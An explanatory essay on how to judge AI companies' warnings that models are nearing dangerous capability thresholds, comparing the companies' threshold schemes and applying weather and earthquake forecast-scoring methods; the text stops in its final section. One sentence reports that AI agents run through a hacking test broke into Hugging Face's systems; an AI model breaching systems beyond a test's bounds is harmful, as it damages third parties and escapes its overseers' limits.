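# Judging repeated early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

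## What a dangerous-capability warning says

A dangerous-capability warning is a public statement that an AI model, or one still in development, is near or may have crossed a level of ability at which it could help cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large hacking campaign. Warnings come from the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from outside organisations that test those models. The practice grew out of safety policies that the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI followed with its own policy that December. In these policies, companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, and commit to having stronger safeguards ready when a model reaches one. A crossing is the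 moment a model reaches a threshold.

By 2026, almost every major new model came with a warning of this kind. Whether these warnings have been accurate depends on what each one claimed, which depends on how the companies test their models.

### From test score to threshold

Nobody can check directly whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, so companies work backwards from the harm. They identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the capabilities it would need for each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause the harm. Companies then choose tests as proxies for those capabilities.

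The tests vary widely. The technical report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, its *System card* (2025), covers long virology problems, questions about bioweapons, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It also covers uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

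OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides capability testing into two tiers. Every model within its scope goes through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower "deep dives" check those results and can include laboratory studies or outside evaluators. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

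Testers also try to draw out the model's full capabilities, a step known as elicitation. They use a variant that seldom refuses and give it the best tools available. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists full elicitation and a timetable for testing among the elements the companies' policies share. OpenAI still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

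A capability threshold describes in words what a model could do in the world, but testers can only check whether the model reaches a certain score on a stand-in test. Deciding whether that score means the model has crossed the threshold takes judgement. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment", Google expects "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

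### Three schemes

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved.

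OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

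Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2024 and 2025, the company had to move up to a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when a model reached certain capability thresholds. These protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time and stronger filters that look for jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get around a model's refusals. A headline that a model "is ASL-3" therefore describes the protections around the model and doesn't establish what the model can do.

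Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has distinguished between two chemical and biological threats: CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, so a CB-2 warning from March 2026 may not mean quite the same thing as one from June.

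Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. These have changed too. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), one hacking CCL required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, which someone could at least try to measure. The 2026 edition requires "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale", which is closer to what people fear but harder to test for.

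The schemes are similar, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google's compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with a science degree, while Google's equivalent concerns "low to medium resourced actors". Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

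### The alert threshold

Google's scheme also includes an alert threshold, which is a test result set below the CCL. This is closer to a forecast with a time limit than anything in the other two schemes. In the 2025 wording, reaching the threshold in Google's "early warning evaluations" signals that a model could reach a CCL "before the evaluations are run again". In the 2026 wording, the alert can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results, and the period runs until Google's next "critical capability assessment", its full comparison of a model with the CCLs.

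Suppose, for example, that a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the CCL, and that models gain about 15 points between rounds of testing. Google would then put the alert at 65, leaving a safety buffer of 15 points. A model that scores 66 is still well short of the CCL, but its successor may not be, so the safeguards should be ready by the time anyone tests it. If progress speeds up to 25 points a round, a model could score 60 without triggering the alert, and the next could score 85. Google therefore reserves the right to test more often, or to move the alert, when the buffer looks too small.

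The definition includes a window within which the crossing may happen. The window has no fixed length and ends at the next assessment. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release and assesses later versions only if they are different enough, so the window's length depends on the release schedule. Anthropic once tied its tests to the calendar instead. In October 2024, it reported that it had promised a round of tests every three months, had finished one round three days late, and had lengthened the interval to six months.

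The word "may" carries no probability, so an alert is not strictly wrong if no crossing follows. When an alert goes off but the model turns out to be far from the CCL, Google may respond by updating the alert threshold. That is sensible, but it means that alerts issued over two years may not all be based on the same threshold.

### Four kinds of warning

Most public warnings take one of four forms, and they commit the issuer to very different things.

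*The threshold is near.* In April 2025 OpenAI described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create meaningful risk of severe harm. This is a claim about the world, that models are close to the threshold and getting closer, but it doesn't specify a model or a date. The evidence is usually a series of rising scores. These show how close models are only if someone knows which score corresponds to the threshold, and often nobody does. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for models improving between tests. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had used rough predictions instead.

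*The next model may cross it.* Here the issuer makes a forecast about a particular model, and Google's alert is the most formal version. The claim about the current model's results is already settled when the warning is published, but the forecast about the next model can still turn out wrong. "Next model" can mean one that no one has trained yet or one that the company has already trained and tested. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warned in August that the upcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI had already tested Astra, and the open question was what further tests would show.

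Taken literally, "we cannot rule out a crossing" means only that the tests have not shown that the model lacks the ability. The statement is consistent with a 2% or a 70% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and it would remain true even if later work showed that the model never had the ability. Such warnings can also become more common for reasons that have little to do with danger. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, the test can no longer show that they lack the ability, so tests that have become too easy can lead to the warning just as stronger models can. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult.

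A company may say that it is treating a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold. This is a precautionary classification that describes the company's own conduct. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help those safeguards are meant to guard against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly refers to the first model that the company "treated as High capability in cybersecurity". Such a decision can be a good one even when a crossing is improbable, because the safeguards may be a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent. But it provides almost no more evidence about the model than a statement that the company cannot rule out a crossing.

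A few statements go further. The notes in *CB Threat Models* list CB-1 as "likely crossed" for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which gives at least a rough probability that the model has crossed that threshold. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, meaning that the crossing has already happened. Announcements like this are the usual way to learn whether earlier warnings were right.

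### Capability, safeguard and harm

People who say that a warning "came true" may mean that the model has the ability, that the company has switched on its safeguards, or that someone has suffered harm. These are separate events, and they don't have to happen in that order.

OpenAI introduced safeguards for Astra before it found that the model had a dangerous cyber capability. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tightened its security controls on 7 August 2026 and paused work that did not meet them, because it could not rule out that Astra had the capability. It found that Astra did have it more than three weeks later. Two days after that, OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful use. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without any finding that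 the model had the dangerous capability they were meant to address.

A model can also have a dangerous capability without causing harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses capability and risk separately. It says Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, describes the model's ASL-3 protections, and puts the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". A year without harm after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning was false, because the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to cause harm. The capability threshold may also be a poor guide to harm, since Google wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how far its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) would translate into real-world harm.

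Harm can also occur without a model crossing a capability threshold. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it placed at Critical, was not involved. The break-in was serious, but it doesn't confirm any warning about the Critical threshold, because the accuracy of a capability warning depends only on whether the predicted crossing happens.

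### One event, seldom seen

Successive warnings are often about the same threshold crossing, because a company reaches a given threshold for the first time only once, however many models it warns about beforehand. On 7 August and again on 18 August 2026, OpenAI told the public that Astra might have Critical ability in hacking, and on 1 September it said that Astra did. Scoring these as two correct warnings counts one crossing twice, and also counts the same preliminary tests twice. Similarly, if no crossing comes, five warnings about five successive models can look like five failures when the issuer has made a single mistake about timing.

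The other difficulty is that people rarely see a model cross a threshold. Hacking comes closest, because an exploit either runs or it doesn't, and OpenAI reports that Astra built working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Whether those count as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is still a judgement. In AI research, one of Google's thresholds is that a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, which people inside the company may be able to see but outsiders mostly cannot. In biology, observing a crossing directly would mean watching a novice build a weapon with a model's help, and no one can run that experiment. In practice, the company that issued a warning usually settles it through more testing and judgement.

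## Turning a warning into a forecast that can be scored

To score a warning, a reader has to know what event the issuer expects, when it may happen, how probable the issuer thinks it is, and what test will settle whether it happened. Published warnings seldom give all four, and a statement like "the threshold is near" gives too little to score.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report on a model released in February 2025, includes a warning that would be hard to score as a forecast. Anthropic had seen some uplift when people worked with the model on stand-in tasks for weapons development, and concluded that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". The warning refers to the next model without giving a date or a numerical probability, and "may" further hedges a claim already hedged by "a substantial probability".

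The predicted event is also unclear. A model might "require" the safeguards because it has crossed the capability threshold, or because Anthropic cannot show that it hasn't, as happened with Claude Opus 4. The warning came true if the predicted event was the use of the safeguards, but the release of Opus 4 does not show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

New safeguards are also a poor event to forecast, because a company that issues a warning can make its forecast come true by adopting them. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. A better event is one the issuer cannot bring about by choice, such as a result on a named test or a finding by an outside evaluator.

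The test has to be fixed before the results come in, and even careful researchers get this wrong. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained hundreds of small models to see whether an alarm could predict when an ability would appear. Howe first counted an ability as present once a model reached half of its own best score. One unusually high score late in training then changed when the ability counted as present, so Howe switched to the same fixed score for every model. Capability thresholds described in words are much less precise than a fixed score, and companies have reworded several of them between warnings.

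### What readers hear in "substantial probability"

Words for probability are less clear than they seem. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences adapted from the 2007 report of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, and asked them to estimate the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind for each one. The IPCC officially defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "likely" as more than 66%, but a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

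Giving people the key to the official ranges hardly helped. Among volunteers who could look at it at any time, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that matched the official one, compared with 3% of those who never saw it. People also erred towards the middle of the scale. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but the median reading was 33% among people who saw no numbers in the sentence itself. If an issuer thinks a crossing has a 5% chance and calls it "very unlikely", half the audience may think the chance is 33% or more.

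Printing the numerical range next to the words did help, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%. Budescu and colleagues recommend using words and numbers together and defining the event precisely. One sentence in their study concerned a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and readers can disagree about what counts as large before they consider how probable it is. The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's hacking threshold is similarly imprecise.

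The volunteers did not rate "substantial probability", but there is little reason to expect readers to agree on it any better, because the phrase isn't in the IPCC's key and Anthropic supplied no key of its own. One reader could reasonably take it to mean 30% and another 80%.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The simplest way to check a series of warnings ignores probabilities and sorts every case into a two-by-two table. CAWCR, an Australian government weather research centre, hosts a standard guide to checking forecasts that includes a made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

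| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster predicted rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| Forecaster predicted no rain | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, here 82 of 105 rainy days, or 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, here 38 of 120, or 32%. People often confuse this with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of dry days on which the forecaster predicted rain, here 38 of 260, or 15%.

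Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm ratio means much alone. A forecaster who predicts rain every day never misses a rainy day, and one who predicts it only under a black sky has few false alarms. The overall share of correct forecasts is an even worse guide. It is 83% here, but someone who always predicted a dry day would have scored 71%. Always predicting that an event won't happen scores even higher when the event is rare. If one new model in twenty crosses a threshold, always predicting "it won't cross" is right 95% of the time but useless as a warning system.

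A hit is also of little use if it comes too late, so forecasters record lead time, the time between the warning and the event. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, which covers 1986 to 2016, reports the share of tornadoes that had an advance warning and the mean lead time for those tornadoes alone. Howe's comparison of two alarms shows why both figures are necessary. The alarms ranked a set of training runs equally well by when the ability would appear, but one typically went off 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training, and the other only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

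The lead time of an AI warning is hard to measure because, although the warning is easy to date, the point when the model crossed the capability threshold is not. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra 25 days after its first public warning about the model. But Astra already existed when the warning came out and may already have had the ability, so the warning may not have come before the crossing at all.

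### Scoring a probability

The table treats a 10% warning and a 90% warning alike, but a scoring rule takes the stated probability into account. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

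Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% to sound more alarming gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and retreating to 50% also gives 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call a rule proper when no other statement gives a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief.

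The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. It differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. If an event occurs after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave the event 0% gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is arguably better for severe and improbable events, because people may prepare for a one-in-a-hundred risk but not for a one-in-a-thousand risk.

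When a warning gives no number, its Brier score depends on how the reader interprets it. A reader who takes "substantial probability" to mean 80% would score the warning 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A reader who takes it to mean 30% would score it 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Once the outcome is known, the issuer can claim to have meant whichever probability scores better.

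Even when a warning includes a probability, one score shows very little about the forecaster. Someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will still take the 0.49 penalty three times in ten. A long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. No such series exists yet for AI warnings.

### Accuracy and usefulness

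*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three things people want from a forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's actual judgment, quality is the match between the forecast and events, and value is the benefit people get from acting on the forecast. The scores above measure only quality.

Consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes, is hard to see from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who used Murphy's scheme to check weather forecasts, admitted that they could say nothing about it. Outsiders have the same problem with AI companies, whose private estimates they rarely see. A proper scoring rule helps indirectly, because forecasters who shade a forecast away from their real belief should expect a worse score, but only if the issuer states a number and expects somebody to score it.

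A forecast's quality doesn't determine its value. The CAWCR guide notes that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps nobody. It also describes a weather model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The model would do badly on most scores, yet a human forecaster could still use it to prepare the public. Anthropic's "substantial probability" may be useful in a similar way. In the same passage, the company said it was speeding up work on filters and monitoring, so the judgement behind the warning had a use inside Anthropic even though nobody outside could score it.

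The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), an instruction to staff of the US forecasting agency, adopts Murphy's three types. It does not let managers rate individual forecasters by their scores, because scores alone seldom capture the full quality of a set of forecasts. It also accepts that over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at airports. This is compatible with the case for honest probabilities if the forecast is treated separately from the decision to act on it.

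### Why most good warnings may fail

Suppose that a loss L has probability p, and that protection, which costs C, would completely prevent it. The expected loss without protection is p × L, so protection is worth buying when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works this out for the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, C is $60. If three sheep worth $200 each are at risk, L is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If his estimates are reliable, up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms, but the villagers in the story gave up on him after two or three.

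With C = 1 and L = 20, the cut-off is 5%. If a perfectly calibrated issuer gives only warnings with probabilities between 5% and 10%, at least nine in ten will be false alarms in the long run. The issuer has made no mistake, and anyone who acted on every warning would have lost less overall than by ignoring them. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, makes the same point with a larger loss. If an attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Grace thinks people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet because they expect to be allowed only one false alarm.

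A high false alarm ratio doesn't by itself show that warnings are bad, because the ratio also depends heavily on the kind of cases that come up. Roulston and Smith show that if forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the issuer warns about everything above a cut-off, the false alarm ratio is half of one minus the cut-off, or 47.5% for a 5% cut-off. An equally good forecaster using the same cut-off, but working where probabilities never rise above 10%, would have a ratio of 90% or more.

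This argument justifies a warning only if the probability really is above the cut-off. A run of failed warnings is more likely if each had a 0.1% chance of coming true than if each had a 5% chance, but this evidence builds up slowly. If each warning independently had a 5% chance, twenty failures in a row would still happen 36% of the time, and it would take 59 straight failures for the probability of such a run to fall below 5%. If the claimed chance were 50%, it would take only five. Low-probability warnings are therefore very hard to refute, and harder still when their windows overlap and they are not independent, which is the subject of the next section.

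Grace recognizes this problem and doesn't want alarmists to be able to raise any number of alarms without accountability, so she proposes collecting detailed track records and scoring them. That seems right, and it requires issuers to put numbers in their warnings, because nobody can build a track record from statements without them.

C includes more than the price of safeguards, because people who tire of false alarms may stop responding. Roulston and Smith modelled this by having the share of people who act on a warning rise with the cut-off. In one simple version, where that share equals the cut-off and protection costs little compared with the loss, the best cut-off rises to about 58%, close to the 60% the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and very impatient users, though, raising the cut-off saved less than 5% of the expected cost.

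Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish probabilities and leave the cut-off to the people who bear the consequences. A warning without a probability depends on somebody's guess about C, L and public patience. A hospital, a software company and a government would each have a different cut-off for the same AI model, and each could apply its own to a published probability. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier findings that people make better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, but still don't get the full benefit.

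### Counting the times nothing happened

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis became famous for it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official over their failure to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeals. If people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster can do well by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

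Their demonstration is a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a knowable part and a random part. The "perfect" forecaster predicts the knowable part, and the "extremist" adds a large fixed amount to that prediction every time. Across all cases, the perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

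The same thing happens with yes-or-no events. Suppose ten of 100 models cross a threshold. A careful forecaster gave every model a 10% chance of crossing, and an alarmist gave every model 100%. On the ten that crossed, the alarmist has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the careful forecaster has 0.81. Over all 100, the alarmist averages 0.90 and the careful forecaster 0.09. Critics who collect only the warnings that failed make the opposite error, which favors forecasters who never warn.

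*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after an extreme event have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because nobody checks their forecasts when the event doesn't happen. The problem is worse when outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scored best even among the extreme cases when enough of the outcome was predictable, but few people would say AI capabilities are that predictable.

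Sorting cases by forecast, never by outcome, fixes this. Someone checking a record should take all the warnings that carried about 10%, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true. Giving extra weight to the disasters doesn't work, because multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues describe specially built scores that can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration, so that the perfect forecaster ranks first again.

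A record with few cases in which the event never happened leaves a further gap, and Howe's experiments show how much such a record can miss. Part of the work used 466 training runs of small models that learned modular arithmetic or recognised handwritten digits. These models show "grokking", in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. Howe defined lead time on the runs where the ability arrived and false alarms on the runs where it never did. To count as usable, an alarm could go off on no more than 5% of the runs where the ability never arrived.

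One group of arithmetic runs contained look-alikes, models that built what seemed to be the right internal structure but never gained the ability. No alarm met the 5% limit in that group, because the look-alikes showed more apparent progress than the successful models did before they succeeded. Another alarm had given 34,200 steps of warning in earlier checks, but it then went off on new runs where the ability never appeared. It was responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training.

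Howe also tested an alarm on a separate set of small language models. It detected a component that normally forms shortly before the models learn to continue a repeated pattern. The alarm went off early on all 30 runs where that ability appeared and on none of the ten where Howe had removed the repetition needed to learn it. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off on all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. Looking only at the successful predictions would not have revealed these false alarms. Requiring a second signal at the same time brought them back to zero.

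These models are tiny and the abilities simple, so we can learn little about the largest systems from the alarms. Judging warnings about those systems still requires negative cases, which companies will find hard to supply. They train each frontier model once, as Howe points out, and have no otherwise identical model in which the dangerous ability was blocked. The closest substitute is a full list of the models each company tested, including those that triggered no warning.

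### Four outcomes for an AI warning

Rain either falls or it doesn't, but an AI warning can end with the company acting as if a crossing had happened while no one knows whether it did. Forcing such cases into "true" or "false" would decide the argument by bookkeeping. Four codes avoid that:

| Code | When it applies | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A published finding establishes that the model crossed the threshold within the window | Outcome of 1 |
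| Treated as crossed as a precaution | The company applied the safeguards without a finding that the model crossed | Score it both ways and report the range |
| Rejected | A published finding establishes that no model covered by the warning crossed within the window | Outcome of 0 |
| Pending | The window is still open, or it has closed without a published finding | No score yet |

Astra counts as a confirmed crossing because OpenAI found that it met the Critical threshold for hacking. Claude Opus 4 at its release belongs in the category "treated as crossed as a precaution". A warning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cross an ASL-3 threshold would have been rejected, because Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from those thresholds.

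The precautionary code matters most, because under the cost-loss rule a company might sensibly switch on safeguards at a 5% chance of a crossing. Counting every such decision as a success would mistake caution for foresight, and counting them all as failures would penalize caution. Scoring each case both ways keeps the uncertainty visible. A 70% warning that ended in a precaution scores between 0.09 and 0.49, and if most of an issuer's record consists of such cases, its average score is a wide range. Later tests can move a case to confirmed or rejected.

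Whoever assigns the codes should use the threshold as it was worded on the day of the warning. Otherwise a company could turn a confirmed warning into a rejected one, or the reverse, by editing its policy.

Pending cases can also distort an issuer's record. A warning can be confirmed on any day of its window but often can't be rejected until the window closes, so a count of resolved cases taken halfway through will make the issuer look better than it is. A warning with no end date can stay pending forever. Such warnings belong in a separate count, because no amount of waiting can prove them wrong.

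## Scoring warnings whose time windows overlap

Suppose an issuer publishes warnings at months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 that a model may cross a certain threshold within the following 12 months. A model crosses it at month 14. The first warning failed, because its window closed at month 12, but month 14 falls inside the other four windows. The issuer can truthfully report that four of its five warnings came true, even though there was only one crossing.

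AI companies' warnings overlap in much the same way, because new models come out every few months and each may bring another warning about the same threshold. Researchers who try to predict financial crises have this problem too.

### Four hits from one crossing

If the issuer had given all five warnings the same probability, 80% would have scored best under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, because four of the five came true. A forecast of 80% averages 0.16 on the Brier score, while 59% averages 0.20.

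But the 80% depends heavily on the publishing schedule. If the issuer had published one more warning at month 13, five of six would have come true, and the best forecast would have been 83%. If the issuer kept publishing every three months until a model crossed the threshold, any crossing after the first year would make four warnings come true, however long it took. The method is just as unfair to the issuer when nothing happens. If no model had crossed by month 24, the issuer would have had five false alarms for those two years.

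### Scoring each quarter once

The remedy is to divide time into periods that don't overlap and ask, for each period, whether a model will cross the threshold if none has done so before. The probability that one will is the hazard. The example has five quarters, ending at months 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The answer is no for the first four and yes for the fifth.

If the hazard is a constant h per quarter, the probability of four quarters without the event and then one with it is (1 − h)⁴ × h. This is highest when h is 20%, so that is the best constant quarterly forecast. It implies a 59% probability (1 − 0.8⁴) of the event within a year.

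The two answers differ because scoring by window counts the crossing four times and ignores most of the time before it. The warning from month 3 counts as a hit, although nine months without a crossing followed it. Scoring by quarter counts those months as three quarters in which "not yet" was the correct answer. A forecast of 80% a year is equivalent to a hazard of about 33% a quarter, which gives only a 20% chance of getting through the first year without a crossing, compared with 41% at a hazard of 20% a quarter.

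Logarithmic scores suit this method because they add up. The probability that the first crossing comes in the fifth quarter is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × (1 − h₄) × h₅,

where h₁ is the forecast for the first quarter, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. At 20% a quarter, each quiet quarter costs 0.22 and the last quarter costs 1.61, for a total of 2.50. That is exactly the logarithmic score of a single forecast that gave the whole history its probability of 8.2%. Nothing counts twice, because each forecast takes the earlier quarters as known and covers only what is new. This remains true if the issuer revises the hazard every quarter as evidence comes in.

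*Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) describes the same procedure for events such as earthquakes, with a yes-or-no logarithmic score for each slice of time. The Brier score also works with separate quarters, and its best constant forecast is again 20%, but its total depends on the length of the slices. Four quarters without an event, each forecast at 20%, give a total Brier score of 0.16. If the scorer uses months instead, the matching hazard is 7.2% per month, and the total for the same year is 0.06. The total logarithmic score is 0.89 in both cases.

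The 20% is still a very rough estimate. By the usual 95% standard, a first crossing in the fifth quarter is compatible with any hazard between about 0.5% and 60% a quarter. At 60%, the first four quarters would pass without a crossing about one time in 40, and at 0.5%, a crossing would occur within five quarters about as often.

Real warnings seldom give quarterly hazards. If an issuer gives a 59% chance for the year, a scorer can convert it to an equal hazard of 20% in each quarter, then replace the old figure when the next warning comes out, so that only the newest forecast for each quarter is scored. The scorer can keep a separate tally of how well the issuer forecast nine months ahead, but adding it to the main total would bring back the double counting.

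### Per event, per day, or per separate window

Earthquake forecasters have compared several ways of summarising such a record. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) scored five models that predict how many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more will strike each part of Italy in the next seven days. The models issue a new forecast every day, so every earthquake falls into seven windows. Over 5,514 days of forecasts, 262 earthquakes appear in the record 1,834 times.

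A scorer can add up one model's advantage over another across the whole record, divide that total by the number of earthquakes, or divide it by the number of days. The leading single model beat one rival by 464 points in total, by 0.25 per earthquake and by 0.084 per day. Brehmer and colleagues prove that the three measures are multiples of the same quantity, so they always rank two models the same way. The total grows with the length of the record, so it is awkward for comparing issuers that started at different times.

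A score per event has the advantage of showing how much an issuer knew beforehand. *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008) measures this knowledge in bits, against a baseline in which events arrive at a constant rate. Suppose an issuer in the five-quarter example had given a 10% hazard for each of the first four quarters and 50% for the fifth. These forecasts would give a first crossing in the fifth quarter a probability of 33%, compared with 8.2% under a constant 20% hazard. That is four times the probability, or an advantage of two bits for the one crossing.

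Dividing by the number of crossings is impossible before the first one, and it tempts people to look only at the crossings. The standard test in earthquake forecasting had a similar flaw. It estimated the margin of error only from places and periods with earthquakes, and Brehmer and colleagues found that its results were unreliable. Days without earthquakes matter because models can differ most on them. One model, LM, usually predicted the most earthquakes, so it often scored best when one struck and generally worst when none did. Over all days, a weighted average of three models scored slightly better than LM, though the difference could have been due to chance.

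Another option is to keep only windows that don't overlap. This is simple and avoids counting any period twice, but it discards data, and the result depends on where the scorer starts. In the example, starting at month 0 leaves two windows, one failure and one hit, while starting at month 3 leaves only one window, a hit. Scoring by quarter uses the whole record and doesn't require choosing a starting point, so it is the better method wherever an issuer's warnings can be turned into hazards. The average score per quarter can then be compared across records of different lengths.

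### Windows that are still open

At any moment, some of an issuer's most recent windows will still be open. Counting them as failures understates the issuer's accuracy, because those warnings could still come true, while leaving them out until they close overstates it.

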